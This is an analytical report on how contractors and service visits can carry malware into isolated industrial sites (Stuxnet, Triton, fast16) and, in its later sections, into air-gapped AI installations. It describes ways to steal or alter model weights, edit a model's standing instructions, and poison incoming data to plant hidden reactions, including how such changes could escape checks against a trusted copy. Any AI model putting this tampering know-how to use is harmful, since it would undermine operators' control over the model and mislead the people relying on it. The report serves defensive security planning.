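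Industrial companies often cannot detect an infection. The security company Dragos estimates in its *OT Threat Landscape 2026* (2026) that fewer than ten percent of industrial networks have meaningful monitoring. In 30 percent of the 2025 incidents it describes, the investigation began because someone noticed that something seemed wrong, without any alert from a security system. In the 2022 survey, 35 percent of respondents did not know whether attackers had got into their organisation.

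Even when somebody finds a case, it may not become public. ICS-CERT counted 198 incidents in the year to September 2012, but these were only the ones that companies and their partners reported, and the agency usually kept the victims anonymous. The NRC had the authority to investigate Davis-Besse, and TSMC had to explain late deliveries to its customers. But a plant that finds a virus on a contractor's drive and throws the drive away has no comparable reason to tell anyone.

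The published cases therefore probably overstate how much damage a typical infected drive does and understate how many such drives there are. They also leave out most successful secret attacks, whose damage nobody can estimate. Secret services have reason to hide their successes, and a plant may blame the damage on a faulty part, as engineers did at Petro Rabigh in June 2017.

Ordinary equipment failures are also sometimes mistaken for attacks. After a pump failed at a water utility near Springfield, Illinois, reports claimed that someone had hacked the utility from an address in Russia. ICS-CERT and the FBI interviewed the staff, examined the control system and its logs, and found no evidence of an intrusion. ICS-CERT concluded that water with a high mineral content had probably worn out the pump.

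## Which safeguards would have stopped these intrusions?

No single safeguard would have stopped all of these intrusions. A virus scan would probably have caught the malware on the turbine technician's USB drive in 2012, but no scanner recognised Stuxnet 0.5 when someone submitted a copy in 2007. Comparing a controller's program with a trusted copy would probably have exposed Stuxnet, though only after it had reached the controller.

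### How the main safeguards work

A scanning station is a computer, usually near the entrance, that runs one or more antivirus programs on visitors' removable media before anyone takes them to the control system. At stricter sites, staff then copy the approved files onto a site-owned drive, and the visitor's drive stays outside. NIST's *Reducing the Cybersecurity Risks of Portable Storage Media in OT Environments* (2025), a guide from the US standards institute, recommends scanning media before and after use and treating every drive from an outside source as untrusted. Antivirus programs mostly recognise malware that someone has already analysed, so a station is unlikely to catch a program written for one plant. The station also needs regular updates, which someone has to carry into an isolated site, and it usually checks drives but not laptops.

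Some sites keep their own engineering laptop, which never leaves the premises, and contractors work on it instead of bringing a computer. Infecting the contractor's own laptop in an office or hotel room then gives an attacker no direct way in. But the contractor still has to bring files. Stuxnet 0.5 spread inside Step 7 project files and would have infected the site's laptop as soon as someone opened an infected file there. If engineers use that laptop for every controller, it could spread the payload further than the laptop of a contractor who services only one part of the plant. Specialists also often depend on their own licensed tools and test instruments, so the site would have to buy and maintain a set for a job that may come up once a year.

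Escorts watch visitors work. Under a two-person rule, nobody may do a sensitive job alone, so an attacker has to recruit both people or deceive one of them. Both measures make it harder for a recruited insider to plug in an unapproved drive. They do little to stop an unwitting carrier, who does nothing suspicious. At Natanz, an escort would have watched an engineer load an authorised program from an authorised laptop. If the escort had asked to see the loaded program, an infected laptop would have hidden Stuxnet's additions.

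A data diode is a network link that carries data in only one direction. In a common design, one end has a light source and the other has only a light detector, so no signal can physically return. A plant can use a diode to send readings to a vendor without letting anyone outside send anything back through it. Installed the other way round, it lets files in but no stolen data out. This would have hampered a spying program like Havex, but the incoming files can still contain malware. Neither setup protects against an engineer who walks in with a laptop. Langner considers all filtering of network traffic insufficient because contractors often connect directly at the control cabinet.

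A code signature fails if someone steals the issuer's secret key, as happened with Stuxnet's drivers, or alters the program at the vendor before the vendor signs it. Many of the files that engineers carried had no signature. Stuxnet could add itself to Step 7 projects without invalidating any signature, and the controllers accepted its code without checking for one. Signatures would have helped in the Havex campaign if the vendors had signed their installers and kept the keys off their web servers, and if customers had checked the signatures. A checksum, a short number computed from a file, is a simpler test, and NIST recommends comparing checksums when files travel between a contractor and a plant. The checksum should travel separately from the file, because an attacker who can replace the file can often replace a checksum stored next to it.

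Engineers can also read the program back from a controller and compare it, block by block, with a trusted copy kept elsewhere. They would have needed a clean computer to detect Stuxnet this way, because its false library hid the extra blocks on infected workstations. Langner points out that a simple search for one file name would have shown whether a computer was infected. However, nobody at Natanz could have known the name before analysts published it. Until then, engineers would have had to compare the whole Siemens folder with a fresh installation, which would have revealed the renamed original library as an extra file.

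Comparing a controller's program with a trusted copy detects an intrusion but does not prevent it. Someone also has to update the copy after every legitimate change, and a copy made from an infected controller includes the infection.

### What current rules require of contractors

The strictest of the rules discussed here apply to the North American power grid. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes binding security standards for the companies that run the grid, and the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) approves them in the United States. Its standard CIP-010 covers laptops and other devices connected for 30 days or less. The version in force in 2026 is CIP-010-4, from October 2022. Before a contractor's laptop connects to an important control system, the company must review how the contractor keeps it patched and free of malware, decide whether that is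 enough, and take any further steps it considers necessary. The company must also specify who may use removable media and where, and scan the media on a computer outside the control system.

FERC approved a successor, NERC's *CIP-010-5*, in March 2026. According to Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Approves Virtualization CIP Reliability Standards and Definitions* (2026), it takes effect in April 2028. The new standard keeps the plans for contractors' devices and removable media. It also keeps the duty to verify who issued a piece of software and that it arrived unaltered, but only where the supplier offers a way to do this. The duty to verify software does not cover computers that merely share a protected network with the control system. NERC (2026) is drafting a revision that would give those computers more protection.

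Companies may set aside their plans for laptops and drives in "CIP Exceptional Circumstances", which NERC defines to include equipment failures that affect safety or the reliability of the grid. An unfamiliar specialist is most likely to arrive in a hurry during such a failure, and a saboteur could cause one that looks like an ordinary breakdown.

At the most important sites, CIP-010-5 also requires a check at least every 35 days for unauthorised changes to security measures, such as network settings, login methods and installed software. The check might not cover a change to a valve program that affected none of these. Even if it did, Stuxnet's speed payload waited only about 13 days before it acted, so it could have acted between checks.

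Less important sites come under a different standard, CIP-003. Its ninth version took effect on 1 April 2026, according to ReliabilityFirst's *RF Compliance Program Update Letter* (2026), and adds controls on vendors' remote access. ABS Consulting's *NERC CIP-003-9 Compliance Action Guide* describes a utility whose plant managers did not know how often vendors connected to their systems. The utility asked its turbine-control vendor to switch from a direct backdoor connection to a monitored one. The backdoor was similar to a line that Davis-Besse had overlooked more than twenty years earlier.

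The international standard IEC 62443-2-4, whose second edition appeared in December 2023, lists what contractors should be able to offer when they install or maintain a control system, such as background checks on staff, malware scans of portable media, controlled remote access and backups. The standard is voluntary unless a contract or law makes it binding, and the plant has to choose which capabilities to demand. A certificate shows that a contractor has suitable procedures, but a laptop the contractor brings to the plant could still be infected.

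NIST's guidance is also voluntary for private plants. Its main guide to industrial systems is SP 800-82, whose third revision appeared in September 2023. SEQRED's *USB Removable Media Security in ICS Networks* notes that this revision includes security measures adapted to industrial systems, some of them for removable media. The two-page guide of 2025, SP 1334, recommends labelling each drive with who may use it and on which system, locking unused ports or filling them with epoxy, and setting up alerts for when a drive is inserted.

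### Four cases

The table applies these safeguards and prompt patching to Stuxnet and three other intrusions: the worm that entered Davis-Besse through a consultant's data line, the virus on the turbine technician's drive, and the Triton attack on safety controllers in Saudi Arabia. The results are judgements from published accounts, because nobody has tested these safeguards on the plants involved.

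| Safeguard | Stuxnet | Davis-Besse, 2003 | Turbine controls, 2012 | Triton, 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scanning station | No effect before mid-2010 | No effect | Probably stop | No effect |
| Site-owned laptop | Stop infected laptops, not infected project files | No effect | No effect | No effect |
| Escort or two-person work | Possibly stop a recruited insider | No effect | No effect | No effect |
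| One-way link | No effect on the way in | Probably stop | No effect | Probably stop |
| Code signatures | No effect | No effect | Possibly stop | No effect |
| Comparison with a trusted copy | Detect, from a clean computer | No effect | No effect | Probably detect |
| Prompt patching | Little effect | Stop | Unknown | Little effect |

Patching would have done little against Stuxnet because version 0.5 used no flaw in Windows and the later versions used several that Microsoft had not yet fixed. Siemens was slower than Microsoft to fix its software. Langner writes that Siemens first disputed that its engineering software had any vulnerabilities, then fixed one of them two years later. Antivirus companies could recognise Stuxnet from the summer of 2010, too late to prevent the centrifuge losses at Natanz.

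Monitoring the plant's internal network might have revealed the later versions. In Langner's laboratory, an infected WinCC computer queried the controllers every five seconds for data that only Stuxnet could have put there. He thinks no specialist could have overlooked this traffic, but he also calls the idea of detecting such attacks in network traffic completely unvalidated. The two views are compatible because his team already knew that the computer was infected, while staff at Natanz had no particular reason to look.

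At Davis-Besse, the patch that Microsoft had published six months earlier would have been enough to stop the worm. A one-way link would also have kept it out if the consultant's application only needed to receive data from the company. If the consultant also had to send data in, the company would have needed a firewall on that line, like the one that blocked the worm elsewhere.

The virus in the turbine controls was apparently common criminal software, so an up-to-date scanner would probably have found it. An escort would only have seen a technician installing scheduled updates. Code signatures might have helped if the control computers ran only approved programs, a method called allowlisting that NIST recommends. Comparing the controllers' programs would not have revealed the virus, since the reported infection was on ordinary computers.

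The Triton attackers came in over the network, so checks at the gate would not have stopped them. A one-way link out of the safety system probably would have, if the plant had no second connection and its engineers were willing to make every change on site. Comparing the controllers' code with the original after the first shutdown in June 2017 would probably have revealed the changes, but only if someone did so before cutting the power, which according to Schneider erased the controllers' memory. The simplest precaution was to switch the controllers out of program mode after maintenance, because the attackers could not overwrite a controller in any other mode.

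### Are the basics beside the point?

After Stuxnet, the usual advice was to rely on air gaps, antivirus software and patches, which Langner takes as evidence that people had not understood the attack. Contractors have permission to cross the air gap. Antivirus software looks for known malware, so it can miss a new program written for one target. Ordinary patches correct programming errors, but Stuxnet did not exploit any in the controllers.

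In a 2012 comment on Sanger's book about the programme, Langner concluded that plant operators must check the security of their contractors and vendors. He called operators "negligent" if they continued to trust these firms without checking, however large or reputable the firms were. His example was Siemens, which, according to the book, had installed the controls at Natanz and carried the malware in. The names that researchers later extracted from the infection logs belong to Iranian companies, so Siemens may have been the wrong example, but the advice still applies.

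Langner's argument doesn't apply to most infections, which are nothing like Stuxnet. Basic measures would have stopped Slammer and probably the virus in the turbine controls, and most of the worms and viruses that Kaspersky finds on industrial USB drives are just as ordinary. Forescout's *NIST Compliance for SP 1334* gives another example, Ramnit, which now infects engineering workstations but was originally used by criminals to steal from bank accounts. Forescout sells security products, and one example doesn't show how common such infections are. Nobody has counted how many infections basic measures prevent at isolated sites, but they would very likely prevent most ordinary ones.

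Langner estimates that well over half of Stuxnet's development cost went into hiding the attack. He expects imitators to care less about disguise and to attack many similar plants at once. Such malware would be easier to notice, and once one victim reported it, antivirus companies could help the others recognise it. Scanners would therefore be more useful against imitators than they were against Stuxnet.

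He accepts some of the basics, since he calls separating networks a good thing in itself. He disagrees mostly about what else a plant should do, and he is right that it has to verify something. But reviewing a contractor's security practices, as CIP-010 requires, would probably not have exposed Stuxnet, because in early 2010 a laptop could have carried it despite having current antivirus software and every available Windows patch. Such reviews mainly reduce the risk from common malware. To find malware written for one plant, engineers have to inspect what the contractor has left on the controller, using a computer the contractor has never touched.

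### How a code signature becomes unreliable with age

Flame, a spying program discovered in 2012, carried a forged Microsoft signature, although nobody had stolen Microsoft's key. To sign a file, a computer reduces it to a short fingerprint with a formula called a hash function, then signs the fingerprint. If two files have the same fingerprint, a signature on one is valid for the other. In 2004 researchers published pairs of files with matching fingerprints for MD5, a widely used hash function, and in 2008 others used this weakness to forge a certificate that browsers would trust.

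One Microsoft licensing service still issued certificates based on MD5. Flame's developers prepared a false certificate with the same MD5 fingerprint as a genuine one, obtained the genuine one from this service, and transferred Microsoft's signature to the false one. They could then sign software as if they were Microsoft. An infected computer offered Flame to others on its local network as a Windows update, and those computers installed it. Microsoft revoked the certificates in June 2012. On an isolated network, a revocation takes effect only when someone carries it in, so the computers there may keep trusting a forged or stolen signature long after computers elsewhere have stopped.

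Signing keys also weaken with age. Many signatures use RSA, which is secure only as long as nobody can find the two large prime numbers whose product is part of the public key. That product was once commonly 1,024 bits long. Kovacs (2026), in *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack*, reports that in November 2026 the company's agents and human cryptographers found more efficient ways to forge signatures with such keys and to find the two primes. Keys of 2,048 bits or more remain secure. Antipov (2026), in *Четыре миллиарда запросов ради одной подделки. ИИ испытал границы RSA*, puts one forgery at four billion queries and the saving in computation at a factor of 3.5.

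Those queries probably have to go to the device that holds the signing key, so the attacker would need prolonged access to the vendor's equipment. Factoring is the greater danger to old machines because it requires only the public key, which is stored in every device that checks the vendor's signatures. *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?* (Eisele, 2026) describes how Stephen Weis factored an 896-bit challenge number in September 2026. It took him ten days and about 30 GPU-years (a GPU-year is one graphics processor running for a year).

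A standard formula gives a rough idea of what longer keys would cost. For a number n, the work of the best general factoring method grows approximately as

exp(1.92 × (ln n)^(1/3) × (ln ln n)^(2/3)).

By this formula, a 1,024-bit number takes about 30 times as much work as an 896-bit one, or about 900 GPU-years. A government or a large company could do that in about a month with ten thousand GPUs. A 2,048-bit number takes tens of billions of times as much work as the 896-bit one. The formula leaves out memory requirements and any saving from DeepMind's method, so these figures are only order-of-magnitude estimates.

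Industrial equipment can stay in use long after the cryptography it was designed with has become weak. Langner writes that the large Siemens controllers at Natanz came onto the market no earlier than 1999, and that plants take around ten years to adopt such technology. A device designed in 1999 and installed in 2009 might still be running in 2039. Its designers could reasonably have chosen MD5 and 1,024-bit RSA, both widely used at the time.

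Replacing the public key and the program that checks update signatures may be impossible later. Designers often store both in memory that nobody can rewrite, because an attacker who could rewrite it could substitute another key. This also prevents the vendor from switching to a longer key or a better method. Once someone can forge signatures, the owner can keep accepting updates that may be forged, stop updating, or replace the hardware. The vendor may also have gone out of business by then, or lost its signing key.

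The National Security Agency (NSA) gave a similar warning in December 2026, mainly because quantum computers could factor RSA keys of any practical length if engineers can build them large enough. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) quotes the NSA as saying that equipment bought without quantum-resistant protection could "require costly hardware replacement". For systems that cannot yet change, the NSA suggests 3,072-bit RSA as a stopgap. A presidential order from June requires quantum-resistant signatures on the US government's most important systems by 2031.

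On the same day, the NSA and two other US bodies announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptographic systems in use, but said they saw no immediate and widespread threat. The experts consulted for *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) found no evidence that AI had broken modern encryption, but still advised businesses to adopt the new methods quickly.

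The new signature methods can weaken too, so a buyer who installs the best one available today cannot be sure that it will last thirty years. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses* describes how a researcher, working with one of the company's AI models, found an attack that halves the effective key size of HAWK, a candidate for a future quantum-resistant signature standard. If breaking a scheme should take 2^128 steps, halving the exponent leaves 2^64, which a well-funded attacker could carry out. According to Matishak and Martin, Anthropic later published a theoretical attack on the wider family of lattice methods, to which several of the new standards belong. The company said that this attack had no practical consequences for today's systems but lowered long-term confidence in them.

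Regulators already make allowances for old equipment that cannot meet newer requirements. According to FERC's *Virtualization Reliability Standards* (2026), the commission introduced exceptions in 2008 so that companies would not have to scrap long-lived equipment early. Companies have had to apply for these exceptions, but under the standards that take effect in 2028, they can decide for themselves that a device cannot meet certain requirements and choose an equally effective substitute measure. FERC feared that it would lose oversight, so it ordered NERC to set clear criteria and make companies report each use of the exception.

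A plant can rely less on old signatures by checking each file when it arrives, while the signature can still be trusted, and recording its own fingerprint of the file with a current hash function. Decades later, engineers can use this record to confirm that nobody has changed the file. The record cannot show whether an update is genuine if the vendor issues it after attackers have learned to forge the vendor's signature.

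## Who would service an isolated AI installation, and what could they tamper with?

An isolated AI installation, like any large computing site, needs technicians for its computers, cooling and power supply. Someone also has to bring in the model weights, the learned numbers that determine the model's behaviour. Almost any of these people could stop the machines, but far fewer could copy the weights, and very few could secretly change the model's behaviour in a way they chose.

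### A model that arrived in briefcases

In January 2025 OpenAI agreed to put one of its models on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos, the nuclear weapons laboratory in New Mexico. Axios' *OpenAI to provide its models to Los Alamos, other national labs* (2025) reported that OpenAI and Microsoft would install it together. That May, an OpenAI representative arrived with armed guards and locked metal briefcases holding the weights of its o3 model, according to Vox's *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer*. The laboratory's computers have no connection to the internet. By late August o3 was running on a classified network, where the laboratory planned to use it for work such as studying how plutonium ages (Los Alamos National Laboratory, 2025).

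The guards protected the weights from theft on the way but could not tell whether someone had altered the files before the briefcases were locked. To detect that, staff would have to compare a cryptographic hash of the delivered files with one that OpenAI had sent separately. Neither Vox nor the laboratory describes such a check or explains how later versions of the model arrive. A vendor's employee carried removable media into an isolated site with everyone's approval, and attackers exploit this kind of visit.

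Scientists at two other weapons laboratories, Sandia and Lawrence Livermore, also use the model, and Vox reports that users reach it from their desktop computers. Livermore is in California, so the isolated network presumably covers sites in two states, each with its own equipment and technicians. Moving Venado to the secure network cut off several unclassified research projects, which is one reason Los Alamos planned two more supercomputers for 2026.

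### Training without the live internet

OpenAI also said in October 2026, after a series of incidents, that its most advanced models would no longer have internet access during training (Campbell, 2026, *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*). The models now use a stored copy of the web, according to Kitson (2026) in *OpenAI disables live Internet access during training of advanced AI models*.

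On 18 November OpenAI published a fuller account, *Managing frontier AI risk*, which describes keeping models in "sandboxed environments" that limit what a program can reach. If monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet, the training job stops automatically, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). Research jobs also stop producing output within 35 seconds of an order to stop.

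This is probably weaker than an air gap. OpenAI would have little reason to watch for a model reaching the internet if no connection existed, so some path presumably remains. The company also has to bring software in and take finished models out. The new rules limit what a model can reach, but we can't tell from them which people have access to it. Somebody also has to refresh the stored copy of the web, and each refresh brings in material from outside, as a software update does.

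### Who needs access, and what can they reach?

The American computer maker HPE built Venado with 2,560 Nvidia chips that combine a general processor with a graphics processor (GPU), the type of chip that runs most AI models. It also has 920 chips without a GPU. Liquid flows directly over the hot parts to cool them. Gary Grider, who runs the laboratory's supercomputing, told Vox he had never expected to spend so much time "thinking about power and water".

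Los Alamos names the suppliers but does not say who services the machine, so the following table is inferred from how such installations are built.

| Who | Works on | Could reach |
|---|---|---|
| Server and chip technicians | Processors, memory, circuit boards, firmware | Weights while the machine is using them; low-level software |
| Network engineers | Switches and cables | Data passing between machines; the isolation itself |
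| Storage technicians | Drives, tapes, backups | Stored weights, including copies on discarded drives |
| Cooling contractors | Pumps, valves, chillers and their controllers | Temperature, and so whether the machines can run |
| Power contractors | Switchgear, batteries, generators and their controllers | The electricity supply |
| People who deliver software or weights | Files on removable media | The model's behaviour, without touching any hardware |

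A cooling contractor can often work in a separate plant room without seeing a server, but a chip technician has to open the machine that holds the model's weights. A network engineer can end the isolation by plugging in a cable for a remote repair and forgetting to remove it, much as FirstEnergy lost track of a consultant's data line at Davis-Besse.

Routine maintenance could also take information out of an isolated site. A vendor diagnosing a fault may ask for log files, which someone has to carry out. The vendor may also want the faulty part back, and that part could contain information too.

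### How often does the hardware fail?

In 2024 Meta reported 419 unexpected interruptions during a 54-day period of training its Llama 3 model on 16,384 Nvidia GPUs. It attributed more than half of them to faults in the GPUs or their memory. At that rate, a site would have roughly one such fault a year for every ten GPUs, which is close to the share of centrifuges that could fail each year at Natanz.

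These figures are old for AI hardware, but Venado's GPUs belong to the same generation as Meta's. If they failed equally often, Venado would have about 250 GPU faults a year, or five a week. The estimate is rough because Meta was running a single training job at full load, and Los Alamos uses Venado differently.

Not every fault requires a visit. Meta's staff had to intervene substantially only three times in the 54 days, because software restarted the job in almost every other case. Some faults go away after a restart. Others leave a broken part, but the operator can switch off that server and have a technician replace several parts in one visit. Frequent failures give a saboteur cover, but they don't necessarily require weekly visits by outsiders.

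Entire machines also wear out or become obsolete quickly. Supercomputers at Los Alamos used to last five to six years and now last three to five, according to Vox. Each replacement brings thousands of new chips into the site at once, along with the people who install them.

### Stopping the machines

An attacker could stop an AI installation without knowing anything about AI. Pumps, chillers and power switches usually run on ordinary controllers, as the valves at Natanz did, and changing the controllers' programs could cut off the coolant or the electricity. Untargeted malware can also halt a site, as happened at TSMC's chip factories in 2018.

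A cooling failure would probably do limited damage, and staff would notice it within minutes. Manufacturers design processors to slow down or switch off before they overheat, so a failure usually delays work but leaves the chips intact.

A patient attacker might vary the temperature within limits that trigger no alarm, so that parts wear out early. This would resemble the valve attack on the centrifuges. Faults might rise from five a week to seven without anyone suspecting sabotage. No source documents such an attack on AI hardware. An operator could look for one by recording temperatures with sensors independent of the cooling contractor's controllers.

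### Copying the weights

A thief who copies a model's weights can run the model elsewhere, without paying for its training and without any restrictions its owner placed on its use. The main study of this risk is *Securing AI Model Weights*, published in 2024 by RAND, an American research institute. In it, Nevo, Karpur and colleagues compared what different attackers could do, from opportunistic criminals to the best-equipped states. They identified 38 distinct ways of attacking and defined five security levels, according to a summary, also titled *Securing AI Model Weights*, by Irregular, the company of one co-author. *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, explains that a site at level 1 can withstand amateurs, while level 5 is meant for a site that a state's hackers have made a priority.

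Several of these attacks could happen through servicing. The law firm Hogan Lovells, in its summary of the categories, lists electronic waste and portable devices placed near the machines among the physical routes. It also includes attacks through equipment the organisation uses and through outside developers. A failed drive returned to the manufacturer may still hold readable weights, so an operator should encrypt its drives or destroy failed ones on site.

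In March 2026 the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group, published a first draft of detailed requirements for RAND's highest security level. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) proposes keeping the weights in "Weight Enclaves", rooms of computers inside a larger air-gapped network. Hardware limits how much data can leave an enclave per second. At a limit of one million bits per second, copying two terabytes of weights (16 trillion bits) over the network would take 16 million seconds, or about six months.

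The limit does not stop a technician with physical access, who could carry out a two-terabyte drive in a pocket. Encryption helps more, but a chip has to decrypt the weights before it can calculate with them. Thiergart and colleagues therefore want chips that resist tampering, and they note that the makers of commercial AI chips exclude physical attacks from the threats they design against. A technician who opens a server may have the access needed for such an attack, though reading data from a working chip also takes rare skill and equipment.

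Comparing the weights with a trusted copy cannot reveal a theft, because copying a file leaves it unchanged. Research ideas are also worth taking, and RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* points out that a valuable one may fit into a few lines of code or a brief conversation, or be visible on a screen. A technician under escort could learn such an idea without touching anything.

### Falsifying results: the case of fast16

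An attacker could fairly easily degrade a model's results in a crude way, such as by overwriting part of the weights at random, but a comparison with a trusted copy would expose the change. A saboteur might also imitate silent data corruption, in which processors occasionally make calculation errors without reporting a fault. Making results wrong in a way that specialists accept for months is much harder.

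The developers of fast16, the sabotage program from 2005 that SentinelOne described in April 2026, tried to do this to engineering calculations. In May, Symantec's *Fast16* identified two of the targeted programs as LS-DYNA and AUTODYN. Engineers use them to simulate events such as car crashes and explosions. Fast16 interfered only with simulations of high explosives compressing uranium, a central step in designing a nuclear weapon. It worked as follows:

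1. A driver deep inside Windows watched programs as the computer read them from the disk, and compared them with 101 patterns of code.
2. When a program matched, the driver altered it on its way into memory.
3. The altered program gave correct results until a suitable explosion was under way and the simulated uranium had passed a density of 30 grams per cubic centimetre. The metal's normal density is about 19.
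4. From then on, it reported pressures that were too low, and it increased the error gradually so that the curve showed no sudden drop.

In one variant, the reported pressure fell along a straight line, from its true value at a density of 30 to one percent of the true value at 60. The share of the true pressure that the engineers saw at density ρ was therefore

1 − 0.99 × (ρ − 30) / 30.

At 33, the density Symantec tested, they would have seen about 90 percent. A car crash never compresses metal that far, so anyone who checked the software with an ordinary simulation would have found nothing wrong.

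It's unclear what the engineers concluded from the false results. Zetter Zero Day's *Experts Confirm the Fast16 Malware Was Sabotaging Nuclear Weapons Tests*, based on interviews with two Symantec experts, says the data showed them too little pressure. But Symantec's written analysis allows for a false failure, a false success or merely odd results. It adds that a specialist might have noticed the false results, because other values in the simulation no longer agreed with the pressures.

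There is some evidence that someone did notice. Fast16 contained separate instructions for up to ten versions of the simulation software, and the attackers seem to have added the instructions for one older version after those for a newer one. Symantec suggests that the users saw something strange and went back to the older version, and that the attackers then targeted that one too.

The victim was probably Iran. Reversemode (2026), an independent analysis, calls it plausible that Iran used LS-DYNA in its nuclear work at the time, and notes that SentinelOne found a public reference in which Iranian scientists acknowledged using it. The United States is suspected of writing fast16 partly because the name appeared in a leak of National Security Agency hacking tools, according to SecurityWeek.

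No evidence connects fast16 with a contractor. It spread through shared folders on Windows networks, only to computers with local addresses, and it avoided machines running any of 18 security products. Symantec does not explain how fast16 reached the first computer. The attackers must have learned over several years which software versions their target was using, so they probably had lasting access or a source inside. A supplier or support technician would have known the versions, but malware already on the network could also have recorded them.

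Fast16 changed a program only as the computer loaded it, so the file on the disk apparently stayed intact. Comparing that file with a trusted copy on a clean computer would have revealed nothing. An AI installation could have the same problem if malware altered the weights in memory but left the stored file unchanged.

The Hacker News reported that the attackers wanted every computer in the facility to make the same errors. People usually test a suspicious result by repeating the calculation on another computer, but a second computer in that facility would have confirmed the false result. For this check to work, an AI installation would need a reference machine that never shares a network, a technician's laptop or a software delivery with the main one.

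### Changing behaviour in a chosen direction

An attacker might want a model to give bad advice on one subject and behave normally otherwise. Nobody can tell by looking at the model's billions of weights which ones to change, so the attacker would have to retrain a copy on suitable examples, test that it still performed well on everything else, and then replace the weights at the site. This requires computing power, expertise in AI, and either a copy of the weights or access to the model before delivery. Cooling engineers and most chip technicians have none of these.

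The replacement would also be easy to detect. Any change to the weights changes their fingerprint, so a comparison with a trusted copy would reveal it as reliably as it reveals random damage. The attacker does better by altering the model before its vendor makes the trusted copy, because the altered model at the site will then match that copy.

An attacker can also change a model's behaviour without touching its weights. The software around a model usually adds standing instructions to each request, and someone who can edit them needs little technical skill to change the answers. A fingerprint of the weights would not reveal the edit, so an operator has to check this software and its settings as well. Such an edit would be cruder than retraining, and anyone who read the instructions could spot it.

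Incoming data can have a similar effect. Thiergart and colleagues warn that documents, code and images from outside may contain material meant to mislead a model that reads them, or to plant a hidden reaction in a model that trains on them. The person who delivers such data may not know about this material and may have no access to the machines.

Making a precise, well-hidden change therefore requires far more knowledge than causing damage, but making an imprecise one may not. The people who deliver weights, software and data are the biggest concern, although they may spend less time on site than anyone else in the table.

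### What would the highest security level require of suppliers?

No law requires companies to follow the draft SL5 standard. Its goal is for AI companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029. The draft assumes an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years and up to one billion dollars, which is the kind of state operation that could produce another Stuxnet.

Under the draft, vendors must be escorted constantly in rooms with access to protected weights, and someone must log everything they do. The escort needs the highest of five internal clearances, and two authorised people must be present at all times. The company renews its checks on these people every 13 months. Thiergart and colleagues doubt that private checks are good enough against a foreign state and suggest that governments may have to help.

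An escort would not have recognised Stuxnet on an authorised laptop. Weight Enclaves also require computers to run only software that has passed testing and carries a code signature. That requirement would have been more useful at Natanz, where the controllers did not check signatures. Nobody may write or try out programs directly in an enclave. An attacker would have to steal the signing key, or get malicious code through the tests and have the company sign it.

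Incoming data must wait in a separate area until automatic screening clears it, and staff review all or a sample of what the screening flags. The paper acknowledges that the best available screening is insufficient against sophisticated attackers. Scanning stations at a plant gate have the same weakness.

For hardware, the draft recommends that companies use several suppliers where the market allows it, pass the same security terms down to subcontractors, and inspect important parts with X-rays and electrical tests. It also recommends that buyers test a sample from each delivery of AI chips before accepting it. According to the draft, an attacker who alters a chip during manufacture can bypass every other protection.

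Sampling works well only if the attacker has altered many chips. If the buyer tests a share s of the delivery and k chips are bad, the chance of missing all of them is approximately

(1 − s)^k.

If five percent of the chips are tested, a single bad chip has a 95 percent chance of going undetected, and 50 bad chips have about an 8 percent chance of all going undetected. These figures assume that the test always recognises a bad chip, which is optimistic if a state has tried to hide the change.

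The draft covers little about routine repairs. It builds on a NIST catalogue of security measures and adds requirements to ten of the catalogue's groups, but not to the one on maintenance, which covers repair staff and their diagnostic tools. This may be because the draft concentrates on measures that take years to prepare, and the final version is expected to include most of an existing government baseline. The draft's rules for buildings treat cooling and power lines mainly as openings in the wall that a company must secure, and would not stop an attack through the controllers of a chiller outside the protected room.

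The standard also creates a new task for couriers, because enclaves at different sites may not share a network connection and people have to carry any large transfer between them on encrypted drives. Encryption protects the contents if someone steals a drive, but it doesn't help if the sending computer is infected, because that computer would encrypt the malware along with everything else. The most isolated AI sites might therefore depend on removable media more than ordinary ones do.

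### How far does the comparison with Natanz hold?

The comparison with Stuxnet holds best for cooling and power systems, which run on the same types of controller that Stuxnet attacked. Outside firms often program and repair these systems. Equipment at both kinds of site breaks often enough for some extra failures to pass as normal. An attacker who only wanted to slow down an AI installation could use much of what people learned from Stuxnet.

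An attack on an AI installation would be easier to rehearse than Stuxnet was. Stuxnet's developers needed a secret plant's control program and, reportedly, replica centrifuges. Venado is a commercial supercomputer with commercial chips, so a state could buy similar equipment and practice on it. Cooling systems and local software would differ between sites, however, so the attackers would still need someone to provide those details.

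An AI installation is easier to repair than a centrifuge plant. A crashed centrifuge is scrap, but staff can replace damaged model weights with an identical copy in hours. They can also replace a suspicious server and send it for examination. But replacing the centrifuges at Natanz did not remove the malware that was breaking them, and an AI installation would have the same problem if the malware was in its cooling controllers or server firmware.

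Subtle damage to a model may be harder to detect than damage to a machine. Vibration readings reveal a broken centrifuge, but a model that has become slightly worse still gives fluent answers, and every model makes some mistakes. Staff can ask the model a fixed set of questions each week and compare the answers with its answers when it was new. This would reveal a general decline but miss a change confined to a subject the questions don't cover, just as simulating a car crash would never have triggered fast16.

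## Could such an installation run for decades without trusting outsiders?

With the technology of 2026, such an installation probably could not run for decades without trusting outsiders. Its owner can sharply reduce service visits, but each way of doing so leaves the site dependent on someone else, such as the maker of a spare part or a robot.

### How small risks add up

The following figures are an illustration, because nobody has measured how often a service visit leaves malware behind. Suppose each visit has the same small chance, p, of leaving a compromise that nobody detects. If the visits are independent, the chance that n of them all leave the site clean is (1 − p)^n. The chance of at least one compromise is therefore

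1 − (1 − p)^n.

If an installation receives 200 contractor visits a year, and each visit has a 1 in 10,000 chance of compromising it, the chance of at least one compromise is 18 percent over ten years (2,000 visits) and 63 percent over fifty years (10,000 visits).

Suppose the staff erase every computer and controller each quarter and reload everything from trusted copies. Compromises still occur at an average rate of 0.02 a year, or 0.005 a quarter, but each lasts only until the next rebuild, on average half a quarter. The site is then compromised about 0.25 percent of the time (0.005 × ½).

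| | Over 10 years | Over 50 years |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of at least one compromise | 18% | 63% |
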